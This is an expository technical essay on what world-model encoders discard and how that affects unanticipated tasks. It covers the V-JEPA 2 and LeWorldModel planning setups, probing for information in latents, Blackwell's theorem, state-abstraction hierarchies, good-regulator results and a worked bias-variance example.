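# What world-model encoders should discard, and how discarding affects unanticipated tasks

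## World models, encoders and what it means to discard information

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, usually in response to the actions of an agent such as a robot. An agent can use one to predict what an action will do before taking it. In *World Models* (2026), Zidan, Pan and colleagues trace the idea to an early control system in which Jürgen Schmidhuber gave the controller an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. In 2018, David Ha and Schmidhuber showed with neural networks that an agent could learn entirely inside simulations generated by its own world model.

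Many world models predict a code computed from the camera image rather than the image itself. The encoder computes this code, which is called the latent. It discards some of the information in the image, and whatever it discards is unavailable to every later part of the system. This is often good, since a robot that stacks cups doesn't need the pattern on the wallpaper. But it becomes a problem if the same robot must later do a task that depends on the wallpaper.

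### One camera frame, step by step

An environment has a state, meaning everything that determines what happens next, including positions, speeds, weights and whether a cup is full. The agent receives only observations, such as camera frames, and the encoder turns an observation or a history of them into a latent. A predictor takes the latent and a possible action and predicts the next latent. A planner then searches for the action with the best predicted outcome. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, warns against confusing the latent with the state, because the latent is built from observations and need not match the state one to one.

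*V-JEPA 2* (2025), a paper from Meta, describes a real robot arm that works this way. A fixed camera takes a 256 by 256 pixel frame, and the encoder turns it into a 16 by 16 grid with 1,408 numbers in each cell. The encoder has about a billion parameters, and Meta trained it on internet video and then froze it. Somebody supplies a goal image, say of the arm holding a cup, and the encoder turns that into a latent too. The planner then samples 800 candidate actions. Each is a list of seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it opens. For each candidate, a predictor trained on about 62 hours of robot video computes the latent of the frame that would follow.

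The planner scores each candidate by the distance between its predicted latent and the latent of the goal image. It then samples again around the best-scoring candidates, and after ten such rounds the arm makes the best-scoring movement. The camera then takes a new frame and the planner repeats the process. Each action takes 16 seconds to compute. The arm reached its target position in every trial, and it grasped a cup in 65% of attempts across two laboratories.

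The goal image also goes through the encoder. Suppose the encoder gave the same latent to a gripper held straight and a gripper turned sideways. If the current frame showed the gripper straight and the goal image showed it turned, the distance between their latents would be zero, and the planner could not reduce it by moving the gripper. *V-JEPA 2* describes such a model's capabilities as "inherently limited by the state information encoded in the learned representation space".

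Discarding information is also different from making the code short. The latent for a colour frame of 256 by 256 pixels holds 360,448 numbers, more than the 196,608 in the frame itself. By contrast, the encoder of LeWorldModel, a small system trained for simulated tasks (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), reduces a frame of 224 by 224 pixels from 150,528 numbers to 192. The shorter latent must lose some information, but the length of the longer one doesn't show whether it does too.

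Builders get their encoders in different ways, as *H-JEPA* (2026) sets out. DINO-WM trains a predictor on top of a frozen image encoder, V-JEPA 2 pretrains a video encoder before attaching a predictor, and LeWorldModel and an earlier system called PLDM train encoder and predictor together. *RoboJEPA* (2026) keeps a V-JEPA encoder frozen and scales the robot predictor to billions of parameters. With a frozen encoder, the decision about what to drop came before the predictor's training, and no amount of extra predictor can reverse it. Information theorists know this as the data processing inequality. For any function *t*,

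I(*t*(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Processing an image cannot add information about the cup, so a predictor can get back what the encoder lost only from some other source, such as a second sensor.

### Training signals and collapse

An encoder learns what to keep from its training signal, and a handful of signals cover most current systems. Reconstruction trains the encoder so that a second network, the decoder, can rebuild the observation from the latent. Latent prediction uses no decoder and trains the encoder so that the latent of a hidden or future observation is predictable. Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), including V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel, work this way. Contrastive learning pulls the latents of matching inputs, such as a photograph and its caption, closer together and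 pushes other pairs apart. Action prediction trains a small network to recover, from two successive latents, the action taken between them. Reward or value prediction trains the encoder so that the agent's performance on a given task can be predicted from the latent.

Latent prediction on its own has a cheap and useless solution, which researchers call collapse. Zhu gives the plainest case: an encoder that outputs the same constant for every input. The next latent is then perfectly predictable, the training error is zero, and the latent contains nothing. LeWorldModel therefore trains on two terms,

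loss = ‖predicted next latent − actual next latent‖² + λ · SIGReg.

SIGReg projects a batch of latents onto 1,024 random directions and penalises any departure from a bell curve along each of them. The penalty is large when the encoder maps every input to the same latent. A frozen encoder avoids this collapse more simply, because training the predictor cannot change the encoder's latents.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, removed the SIGReg term. Success fell from 49.3% to 2.0% on PushT, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, and from 82.0% to 10.7% on Reacher, a two-jointed arm. Performance dropped because plan costs became nearly equal, which left the planner almost no basis for choosing between plans. With the term in place, the highest cost in a random batch of plans was between 3 and 30 times the lowest.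 Without it, the ratio was about 1.005.

Total collapse is easy to notice, but partial loss is harder to catch because, as Zhu points out, an encoder may keep the features that are easy to predict and drop the ones that planning needs. Wang and colleagues note that SIGReg constrains the overall distribution of the latents but does not ensure that different inputs get different latents. The latents can therefore be well spread out and still contain no information about which way the cup is facing.

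### Why discard anything at all

One reason to discard information is that an encoder has limited capacity. LeWorldModel's encoder has about 5 million parameters and outputs 192 numbers, so encoding one detail leaves less room for others. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) argues for latent prediction on the grounds that a model without a decoder need not use capacity on changes in lighting and background. Small latents also make planning faster. LeWorldModel encodes a frame with about 200 times fewer tokens than DINO-WM and plans up to 48 times faster.

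Limited data is another reason to discard information. A downstream model trained on a few hundred examples may fit a chance pattern in the background, and removing the background from the latent prevents this.

To predict several steps ahead in a rollout, the predictor takes its own output as its next input, so an error at one step carries into the next. *V-JEPA 2* reports that its predictions become less accurate as rollouts lengthen, and Zidan and colleagues list compounding prediction errors among the field's persistent challenges. Replanning after every action reduces the effect of these errors but doesn't eliminate it. If a screen flickers unpredictably behind the robot and the latent records the flicker, the predictor gets part of every future latent wrong, and those errors affect the computed distance to the goal along with the errors that matter. An encoder that discards the flicker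 avoids this problem, but the robot then can't report that the screen is broken.

### Absent, hard to read, or ignored

A world model can fail at a task because the encoder discarded information the task needs. It can also fail when the latent contains that information, either because the downstream model cannot easily extract it or because the information is easy to extract but doesn't properly affect what the downstream model does. These faults look alike in the model's behavior but need different repairs.

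Researchers try to tell them apart with probes, which are small models trained on frozen latents to predict one variable. A linear probe can only take weighted sums of the latent's numbers, while a nonlinear probe is a small neural network. Maes and colleagues probed latents from a simulated robot arm for the yaw of its gripper, which is how far it has turned about the vertical axis. With LeWorldModel's latents, the correlation between the predicted and true yaw was 0.124 for a linear probe and 0.213 for a nonlinear one. With DINO-WM's latents, the correlations were 0.828 and 0.917. The yaw is therefore visible in the images, and LeWorldModel's encoder has either lost most of it or stored it in a form that neither probe can read well. The comparison is a little unfair because DINO-WM's latents are much larger. If the yaw is absent from LeWorldModel's latents, the only fix is a different encoder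 or another sensor.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, have a good example of information that is present but hard to read: an intercepted message in code. The encrypted text carries as much mutual information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, and to a reader who cannot break the code it is worth nothing. Their remedy is to name the reader. Let V be the set of models that the reader may use, Z the latent and Y the variable of interest. H_V(Y | Z) is the lowest average surprise (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true answer) that any model in V achieves when it predicts Y from Z. H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity with no latent at all. The usable information is the difference:

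I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | Z).

If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with fixed Gaussian noise, it equals the R² of linear regression, up to scaling by the variance of Y. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through processing, so an encoder can lose information and still be useful.

PLDM's latents on PushT retain the block's angle, but in a form that is somewhat hard for a linear model to decode. A linear probe predicted the angle with a correlation of 0.745, and a nonlinear probe reached 0.972. A stronger downstream model would close this gap without any change to the encoder.

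A planner can largely ignore information that the encoder keeps. Wang and colleagues compared four versions of LeWorldModel, trained with and without extra signals such as action prediction. Probes for the state and the actions gave R² values within 0.03 of each other across the four versions, but success on PushT ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%. Their explanation is that a linear probe can rescale each direction in the latent space, while the planner uses a fixed straight-line distance between latents. A variable can therefore be perfectly readable by a probe and still have almost no effect on the planner's score.

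They checked this by ranking 64 random plans by predicted cost and by real cost. The correlation between the rankings rose from 0.280 in the plain version to 0.412 in the best one. This is probably only part of the explanation, because another version with a correlation of 0.420 succeeded only 64.0% of the time.

How well a linear probe recovers the true variables is a much weaker guide to planning when the encoder can stretch distances. On TwoRoom, a simple navigation task, Maes and colleagues found that DINO-WM planned better than LeWorldModel, even though its linear probe reached only 0.824 and LeWorldModel's reached 0.996. This need not conflict with *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026), where planning improved as a linear map recovered the true variables better, because that paper's theory concerns encoders that recover the variables up to a rotation, which preserves distances.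 Language models show a similar gap between linear readability and performance. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe recovered the right answer from the model's internal activity in 74% of the trials where the model had answered wrongly.

### What each test can establish

If a linear probe succeeds on held-out data, the variable, or something closely correlated with it, is present and easy to read. Failure is only weak evidence that the variable is absent because, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains, it may be there in a form that weighted sums cannot extract.

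Nonlinear probes are better than linear ones at testing whether an encoding contains a piece of information. Their failure is stronger evidence that the information is missing, though it does not prove it. According to the survey, however, a high-capacity probe may learn the task itself instead of revealing structure that was already there. Such a probe cannot add information that the encoding lacks, but its success is a poor guide to whether a planner with a fixed distance measure will benefit.

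A decoder trained afterwards can also serve as a probe. *Mind the Gap* (2026) used one to check whether control failed because visual information was lost. The decoded pictures were recognisable, which made a complete loss unlikely. Blurry pictures are ambiguous because a weak decoder can also cause blur. *LePlanner* (2026), which also decodes LeWorldModel-style latents, treats its PushT decoder as too weak for blur to count as evidence about the model.

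Mutual information is an appealing test for absence because it does not depend on the reader, but it is very hard to estimate. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that a method that gives reliable lower bounds without assuming anything about the distribution can almost never certify more than 2 ln N + 5 nats from N samples. With a million samples, the limit is about 33 nats, or 47 bits, so such a method cannot certify that an encoder has kept hundreds of bits about an image. This limit does not matter for one small variable, such as whether the gripper is open. But a low lower bound does not prove that information is absent, and even an exact value would count the content of the encrypted message as fully present.

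### New tasks, new inputs and new policies

An unanticipated task is a downstream task that did not influence the choice of the encoder's training objective, data or labels. People often confuse unanticipated tasks with other kinds of novelty. Zhu's notation helps to distinguish them by using separate symbols for the environment *e*, the task *g* and the policy π (the agent's rule for picking actions).

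When the input changes, the task stays the same but the observations look different, for example because of camera noise, a new tablecloth or a moved camera. V-JEPA 2 reports trying several camera positions by hand before one worked. A new policy on the same task takes the agent to states that were rare in the training data, where the predictor may fail even if the encoder has kept everything. An unanticipated task changes the reward, so a variable that had no bearing on success may now determine it.

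Discarding the same information can help with one kind of novelty and hurt with another. An encoder that drops the background will handle new backgrounds well but fail at any task about the background. A good score under visual noise is therefore no evidence of readiness for new tasks, and may even be a bad sign. When Maes and colleagues teleported objects in mid-sequence, LeWorldModel's prediction error jumped. When they changed an object's colour, the error rose only slightly, and not significantly. This insensitivity to colour is desirable for pushing blocks, but it suggests the model may struggle to sort them by colour. The test doesn't show whether colour is missing from the latent or merely has little effect on the error.

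Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, expresses the hope behind much of this work, that one model of how the world behaves can serve many tasks if users change only the goal or the reward. The same tutorial describes the latent as keeping task-relevant structure and discarding irrelevant details, which raises the question of which task the structure must be relevant to. One answer, from *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026), is that an encoder trained without reconstruction keeps only what affects the next state, which the paper presents as an advantage. The dispute is over whether encoders with such narrow objectives fail at unanticipated tasks, and whether they fail badly enough to justify the extra capacity and data, and the loss of rollout accuracy, that come with keeping more information.

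## What an encoder must keep when the future task is unknown

A downstream model that has unlimited data and can learn any function of the latent will do as well as the latent allows. If it does worse than a model given the full observation, the encoder has discarded information the task needs. Real downstream models have limited data, and discarding information can help them as well as hurt them, but the unlimited case is a good place to start because it has exact answers.

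### Sufficiency for one task and for many

A task, for this purpose, is a set of possible decisions together with a loss, which depends on the decision and on the true state S. The decision might be a guess at whether the cup is full, with a loss of 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. Let L(g | X) be the lowest average loss anyone could reach on task g after seeing the observation X, and L(g | Z) the lowest for someone who sees only the latent Z. The cost of using the latent is the excess loss:

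excess(g) = L(g | Z) − L(g | X).

The excess is never negative, because anyone who has the observation can encode it and make the same decision they would have made from the latent. This is the data processing inequality again, applied to decisions rather than bits.

A latent is sufficient for a task if its excess loss on that task is zero, and sufficient for a family of tasks if this holds for every task in the family. Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021), in *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, judge a latent by its largest excess loss over the family, so success on many tasks cannot make up for failure on one. This standard is sensible when the future task is unknown.

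If an encoder must suffice for all tasks, including tasks about the image itself, it has to give every image its own latent, because for any two images, some task will be to tell them apart. If the tasks concern only the state, the encoder can keep less. Two photographs of the same scene that differ only in camera noise can share a latent, because they support the same beliefs about the scene. In this case, the encoder must preserve the posterior, P(S | X), the probability of each possible state given the observation.

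An agent that sees only part of its world has to form these beliefs, together called a belief state, from its history of observations and actions. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) restates the standard result that a latent equal to the exact belief state is enough to predict future observations and find the best actions for any reward defined on the hidden state. This assumes the agent knows how the world changes, what each state looks like and how rewards depend on states. So one latent can serve every task about the state, although computing it exactly is usually infeasible.

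Kim also points out that a latent can be sufficient for prediction but not for control. For example, a robot might watch someone put either a passport or a phone bill into an envelope. If nobody ever opens the envelope, its contents don't affect any later camera frame, so a latent can drop them and still predict every frame as well as possible. But the robot will fail if its owner then wants passports in the safe and phone bills in the bin. Passive prediction is also not enough to predict the effects of actions. A model can learn from video that umbrellas and rain go together without learning what would happen if the robot opened an umbrella on a dry day.

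### Blackwell's theorem

Often each of two encoders is better than the other at something. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell worked out when this cannot happen. Take two latents, Z₁ and Z₂, and a state with finitely many values. Z₁ is at least as good as Z₂ for every decision problem about the state exactly when someone could produce Z₂ from Z₁ by merging cases or adding noise, without looking at the state. In symbols, there must be fixed probabilities K(z₂ | z₁) such that, for every state s,

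P(z₂ | s) = Σ K(z₂ | z₁) P(z₁ | s), summed over z₁.

If K can produce Z₂ from Z₁, someone who holds Z₁ can generate Z₂ and act on it, so they can do at least as well as someone who holds Z₂. The converse is less obvious. If no such K exists, Z₂ does strictly better on at least one decision problem, even if Z₁ does better on others.

The theorem implies that if an encoder loses any information about the state that the observation contained, there is at least one task on which performance is worse using its latent than using the observation. It doesn't show that anyone will ever want to do that task.

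Many pairs of encoders therefore have no overall ranking. If one encoder keeps only the cup's position and another keeps only its colour, neither latent can be computed from the other, and which is better depends on the tasks. Mutual information hides this because it gives each latent a single number, which makes any two latents look comparable.

### Two bits

Suppose the state consists of two independent fair bits, A and B, and the observation shows both. If an encoder keeps only A, a predictor using its output can recover A exactly but can guess B only at chance. It also can't beat chance at guessing whether A equals B, even though the encoder kept one of the two bits that determine the answer.

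| What the latent records | Information kept | Guess A | Guess B | Guess whether A = B | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 bits | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A only | 1 bit | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Whether both bits are 1 | 0.81 bits | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The encoder in the last row only records whether both bits are 1. Both are 1 a quarter of the time, and then the answer to every task is certain. Otherwise three equally likely states remain, and the better guess on each task is right in two of them. The success rate on each task is therefore 1/4 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.75. This latent contains less information than A alone but gives a higher average success rate over the three tasks.

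An equal-weighted average is only one way to treat an uncertain future. If each task g comes up with probability p(g), the cost of a latent is

expected excess loss = Σ p(g) × excess(g).

If each wrong guess has a loss of 1, keeping only A gives an expected loss of 0.5 × (1 − p), where p is the probability that the task is to guess A. When p is 0.98, the expected loss is 0.01, and few engineers would go to much trouble to keep B as well. The latent that records whether both bits are 1 gives an expected loss of 0.25 whatever the task, so it is better than A alone only when p is below 0.5.

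The size of a loss matters as much as its probability. Suppose B records whether a person is standing in the robot's path, and 2% of tasks depend on B while the rest depend on A. A wrong guess causes a loss of 100 for B and 1 for A. Dropping B then gives an average loss of 0.02 × 0.5 × 100 = 1, while dropping A gives 0.98 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.49. If the encoder has room for only one bit, it should keep B, even though 98% of tasks don't use it.

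Nobody knows these probabilities and losses for a truly unanticipated task, so a designer can at best guess what kinds of task may come up.

### A ladder of state abstractions

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to collect rewards, a new task usually means a new reward. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) order the main methods of merging states from fine to coarse in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a world in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.) Four of these methods are enough to show how much each kind of merging relies on the original reward.

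The bottom rung is the full state, which merges nothing. Next comes bisimulation. According to *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022), it merges two states only if their rewards and their transitions in the merged world are the same. That is, for every action a and every merged group of states c,

R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) and P(c | s₁, a) = P(c | s₂, a).

A coarser abstraction merges two states if each action has the same optimal value in both. An action's optimal value is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then behaves as well as possible. The coarsest of the four merges states whenever they share a best action.

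Suppose a robot meets one box at a time. It can take 5 coins and walk away, or open the box and collect the contents on the next step. It can see which kind of box it faces. Red and blue boxes each hold 10 coins. A gamble box holds either 20 coins or nothing, with equal probability. A rich box holds 100 coins.

| Abstraction | Boxes it merges | A change of reward that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Full state | None | None |
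| Bisimulation | Red and blue | A fine of 20 coins for opening red boxes |
| Optimal values | Red, blue and gamble | The gamble's prize falls from 20 coins to 4 |
| Optimal action | All four | Walking away pays 50 coins instead of 5 |

Opening a gamble box is worth 10 coins on average, the same as opening a red one, so an encoder that keeps only optimal values gives both the same latent. When the prize falls to 4 coins, the gamble is worth 2, and the robot should walk away from gamble boxes but still open red ones, which it can't do if both have the same latent. Bisimulation still works after this change because opening the two boxes leads to different merged states. An encoder that keeps only the optimal action, which is "open" for every box, fails under all three changes in the table because each makes opening the wrong choice for some boxes but not others.

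Bisimulation remains valid for any new reward that treats merged states alike, since its condition on transitions doesn't involve the reward. It fails when the new reward depends on a difference between merged states. This difference can be the colour of a box, or an exogenous variable such as the weather outside the window, if neither the old reward nor anything leading to it depended on the variable. Kim classes MuZero, a game-playing agent from DeepMind, among systems that aim to keep only what matters for values, which makes it among the more likely to fail when the task changes.

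Fragile abstractions can still be worth reusing when the new problem resembles the old one. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* measures this benefit by comparing how long an agent takes to find the best policy in a new problem with and without help from an earlier problem.

### What varied goals force an agent to keep

An agent that does well under many different rewards should have to keep more information than an agent that does well under only one. How much more depends on the rewards.

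Researchers have long tried to prove that good control requires a model. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) claims that any controller that is both maximally successful and simple must be isomorphic to the system it controls, meaning the two share the same structure. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) explains that Conant and Ashby proved something much weaker. Under their definition, a controller that merely copies its input to its output can count as a model. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) similarly objects that the definition covers systems that use no internal model.

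Wentworth's repaired version closely fits the encoder's problem. The agent sees an observation and must decide what to keep before it learns which game it will play. Wentworth assumes that the agent plays optimally and keeps as little information as optimal play allows. The games must also be varied enough that, for any two observations that lead to different posteriors, the best strategy differs in at least one game. Under these conditions, what the agent keeps is equivalent to the posterior P(S | X).

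The proof compares two observations. If they give the same posterior, the same strategy is best for both in every game, so an agent that keeps as little as possible won't distinguish them. If their posteriors differ, the best strategies differ in some game, and the agent must distinguish the observations to play that game optimally.

A small set of tasks can be varied enough to make an encoder keep the whole state. In the two-bit example, guessing A and guessing B are enough, because any two of the four states differ in at least one bit. An encoder that is sufficient for both tasks is also sufficient for judging whether A equals B, although it was not trained on that task. With ten bits, the ten tasks of guessing each bit force the encoder to keep them all, and it can then support any of the 2¹⁰²⁴ yes-or-no questions about the state.

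Noise makes the condition harder to meet. Suppose one blurred frame makes it 70% likely that the cup is full and another makes it 90% likely. The best guess is "full" both times, so a task that only involves guessing doesn't require the encoder to distinguish the frames. The encoder must distinguish them if the robot should pour only when it is at least 80% sure. Tasks force an encoder to keep the exact posterior only if they include a threshold between every two probabilities that can occur.

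*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the older part of this work to outcomes with randomness. But Wentworth's main result still requires the encoder to be exactly optimal, and an encoder that is only nearly optimal in every game may merge posteriors that are close together.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, allow for agents that often fail. Their environment has finitely many states, the agent sees the state directly, it can eventually get from any state to any other, and the probabilities don't change over time. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent must reach each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best achievable probability, so δ is its failure rate relative to a perfect agent. Richens and colleagues prove that one can then work out the probability P of any transition from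 the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose we want to use this method to estimate how likely a cup is to topple when the robot pushes it. The robot chooses between two goals with its first action. If it takes action a, it must then see at most k topples in the next n pushes, and if it takes action b, it must see more than k. A capable robot picks the goal it is more likely to reach. We raise k until the robot switches goals, and k/n at that point estimates the probability that a push topples the cup.

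For an agent with n = 101 and a failure rate of 10%, the bound is about 0.075 for a transition that happens half the time. For a transition that happens 1% of the time, the bound is about 0.015. This is larger than the transition's probability, so the agent need not have learned that the transition can happen. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing can be recovered from an agent that only pursues goals for the next step.

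The experiments used random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still shrank roughly as 1/√n. The proof also needs only about n composite goals, a tiny fraction of the full set, so a fairly simple training set could in principle force an agent to learn the whole dynamics.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act randomly, provided that δ is below one half. At one half, the agent can choose between the two goals by tossing a coin, so its choice carries no information. For agents that don't act randomly, Cifuentes needs choices between only two sequences of subgoals, and the error then falls faster, roughly as log n / n.

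The theorem holds even when the agent can't see the state and every state looks the same to it, because the goals still refer to the true states. After its first action, the agent can do no better on these goals than move at random, since there is no time limit, so its knowledge matters only for that first choice. If the goals refer only to observations, the agent no longer needs to know the underlying world. Cifuentes warns that a penalty for slowness might also make the result false.

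This weakens the case for drawing lessons about encoders. An agent that moves at random doesn't use its observations, so it could be optimal on the goals in Cifuentes's proof even if its encoder gave every input the same latent. The proof establishes that the agent's policy contains knowledge of how the world changes, which is different from a latent that records the current state of the world.

An agent that must reach every goal in the larger family has to recognise states, but that family includes goals about any state, including the state of the wallpaper. If all the goals concern the cup, and the wallpaper doesn't affect the cup, an agent can perform perfectly on all of them without keeping any information about the wallpaper.

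### When an encoder can safely discard

Dubois and colleagues start from the observation that useful tasks tend to have something in common. Recognising a dog gives the same answer when the picture is slightly brighter or a little to the left. They assume that the designer can specify which observations are equivalent for every task of interest, and the encoder then only has to record which group of equivalent observations it is looking at. They call a function that does this a maximal invariant, M(X). Predicting M(X) is the hardest task in the family, so a latent that is sufficient for it is sufficient for all of them. If every task may lose up to δ bits of predictive accuracy, the number of bits needed is

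Rate(δ) = H[M(X)] − δ = H[X] − H[X | M(X)] − δ,

where H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to record a variable. H[X | M(X)] is the saving from the shared invariance.

If no known task depends on the order of a thousand fair coin flips, an encoder can keep only the number of heads, which takes about 6 bits instead of 1,000. This latent is sufficient for judging whether heads outnumbered tails, and by how much. But if someone later wants to know how the first flip landed, the best guess from the number of heads is right about 51% of the time.

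The choice of equivalences greatly affects how much information an encoder keeps. Dubois and colleagues compressed images of handwritten digits under three sets of transformations. All three preserved the digit's identity, but each set removed more of the other information than the one before. The codes took 185.3, 79.0 and 5.7 bits, respectively. Identifying the digit takes about 3.3 bits, so the shortest code has very little room for other details, such as the slant of the handwriting.

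They also built a compressor on top of CLIP, an image encoder trained to match 400 million images with their captions. The compressor treats images as equivalent if they would have the same caption. It reduced an ImageNet photograph to about 1,350 bits, compared with about 1.5 million as a JPEG. Classification accuracy was 76.3%, compared with 76.5% using CLIP's uncompressed latent. But on images of biological tissue, compression lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 80.9%.

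Dubois and colleagues looked for images that shared a code but had different labels, and concluded that the codes kept all the information needed to predict the labels. This check is weak because each code has more than a thousand bits, so two images in a finite collection would almost never share one, even if the codes were close to arbitrary. The fall in accuracy on tissue could therefore come from missing information or from information that has become harder to extract.

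An encoder's performance on a new task can depend heavily on whether its designers guessed the right invariance. In one comparison, two encoders had the same architecture, but one learned from captions and the other, SimCLR, learned from cropped and flipped copies of the same image. After compression, the caption-trained encoder scored 68.0% at recognising car models, while SimCLR scored only 29.6%. SimCLR did better on tissue images, with 81.4% against 78.6%. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that the lost information can't be recovered if the set of tasks changes, and that codes based on captions may not retain enough to trace the outlines of objects. They suggest keeping an original copy of the data. A robotics team can keep its recordings and train a new encoder later, but that doesn't help a robot in the middle of a job, which has to use the encoder it already has.

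*AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) considers how to build small simulated worlds for testing AI agents. Because an agent's senses are limited, the simulation only has to reproduce the interface, which is the set of probabilities of what the agent will observe given what it does. A simulation for a simple robot, for example, can leave out the quantum dynamics of the whole planet.

A model that stores the entire history always works, but its memory grows forever. Rosas and colleagues show that every model an agent could compute as it goes along can be reduced, by a form of bisimulation, to the same smallest model, which they call the ε-transducer. Models that allow negative "probabilities" can be even smaller, but nobody can interpret their states.

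If a lamp switches on or off at every third press of a button, six memory states are enough to predict everything the agent will see, even after a million presses. The states record whether the lamp is on and whether there have been zero, one or two presses since it last switched. They are sufficient for any task whose reward depends only on what the agent will do and observe from now on, but not for reporting how many times somebody has pressed the button.

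This lets a robot with a good camera discard fairly little. The pattern on the wallpaper will be visible in future frames, so a model that predicts the frames has to keep it. The model can discard the exact pattern of a random flicker on a screen, because it does not help predict the next frame, but it must keep the fact that the screen flickers. To discard the wallpaper as well, the designer has to assume something about the tasks, as Dubois and colleagues do.

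### No agent faces every task

Sufficiency for all tasks is too strict a standard for a real system, because most of the decision problems covered by Blackwell's theorem interest no one. Nobody will ask a robot whether the 5,000th pixel of a frame is brighter than its neighbour, for example, so an encoder that discards this information isn't brittle in any sense that matters.

This objection is a good one, but it doesn't show that narrow encoders are safe. Ten tasks were enough to force an encoder to keep ten bits, so an agent with very few tasks may still need everything. Conversely, infinitely many rewards depend only on where the cup is, and none of them requires information about the wallpaper. Merging states causes problems only if the tasks require the agent to tell them apart, and a designer can sometimes judge this without a list of the tasks. A household robot will very probably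 need to know at some point whether a cup is full, but it is much less certain that the robot will never need to know the cup's colour.

A cruder response to uncertainty is to keep as many bits as possible. *More accurate models can be worse* gives a counterexample in which a hungry tourist's map of restaurants and sights is replaced by a long book listing every resident's home. The book contains far more information about the city but is nearly useless to the tourist. The post argues that the source with less information can be more useful even on average over all goals, if it contains something that nearly every goal requires, such as the password to a locked room in which the tourist would otherwise die.

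The two-bit example supports this. There are 16 ways to assign yes or no to the four states. Averaged over all 16 questions, a latent that records only A allows 75% correct answers, while one that records whether both bits are 1 allows 81% with less information. The ranking depends on the measure, though. A alone reduces average surprise slightly more on the three tasks in the earlier table, by a total of 1 bit against 0.93.

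One commenter on the post objects that accuracy is meaningless until someone specifies which questions the model has to answer. The author replies that in practice engineers train models to predict data in general, before anyone knows which questions will matter to the agent. Both are right, and together their points describe the problem with pretrained encoders.

Kim concludes that the best latent is the one that matches its task, and that preserving more information doesn't by itself make a latent better. This is hard to dispute when the task is known, but when it is unknown, it matters whether the larger latent contains the smaller one or merely has more bits. The address book has more bits than the map but doesn't contain it, so Blackwell's theorem gives no reason to prefer the address book. A tourist with unlimited time to find the right page is never worse off with both than with the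 map alone.

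## Bias and variance: when discarding information helps and when it hurts

An encoder that discards the wallpaper keeps a downstream model with few labels from fitting chance patterns in the wallpaper, but it also makes any task about the wallpaper impossible. Statisticians call this a trade-off between variance and bias, and in a simple case we can calculate both exactly.

### Ten features and two tasks

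Suppose that an encoder could compute ten features of each observation, x₁ to x₁₀, and that the quantity to predict is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀ + noise,

where the noise has variance σ². The downstream model has to learn the weights from n labelled observations. To keep the algebra short, assume that the features are orthonormal on these observations. This means that each feature has an average square of 1, and that the product of any two different features averages 0. Assume also a fixed design, in which we measure the error on the same observations with fresh noise.

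Least squares then estimates each weight separately, as the average of xⱼ × y over the n labels. The other features cancel out of this average, which leaves wⱼ plus an average of n noise terms. The estimate is therefore right on average and has variance σ²/n. If the encoder has dropped feature j, the model in effect gives it a weight of 0, and the squared error in that weight is wⱼ². With orthonormal features the squared errors in the weights simply add up, so when the encoder keeps k features the expected error beyond the unavoidable noise is

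excess error = (sum of wⱼ² over the dropped features) + σ²k/n.

The first term is the approximation error, or bias, and the second is the estimation error, or variance. Keeping a feature lowers the total exactly when wⱼ² is greater than σ²/n, so the same feature can raise the total error with 10 labels and lower it with 1,000.

Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the designers planned for a task that uses only features 1 and 2. A narrow encoder keeps those two, while a full encoder keeps all ten. A new task has a squared weight of 1 on feature 1 and 0.5 on feature 3.

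| Labels | Old task, narrow encoder | Old task, full encoder | New task, narrow encoder | New task, full encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.05 |

On the old task, the narrow encoder has a fifth of the full encoder's error for any number of labels. On the new task, the narrow encoder lacks feature 3, which the task needs, and this adds 0.5 to its error. The full encoder has eight extra weights to estimate, which adds 8/n to its error with n labels. The narrow encoder is therefore better below 16 labels and worse above.

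More downstream data reduces the variance of both encoders towards zero but leaves the narrow encoder's bias at 0.5, so its error on the new task cannot fall below 0.5. Unfreezing the encoder and training it on the new task could remove this floor, but estimating its parameters from the downstream data as well would bring back some of the variance.

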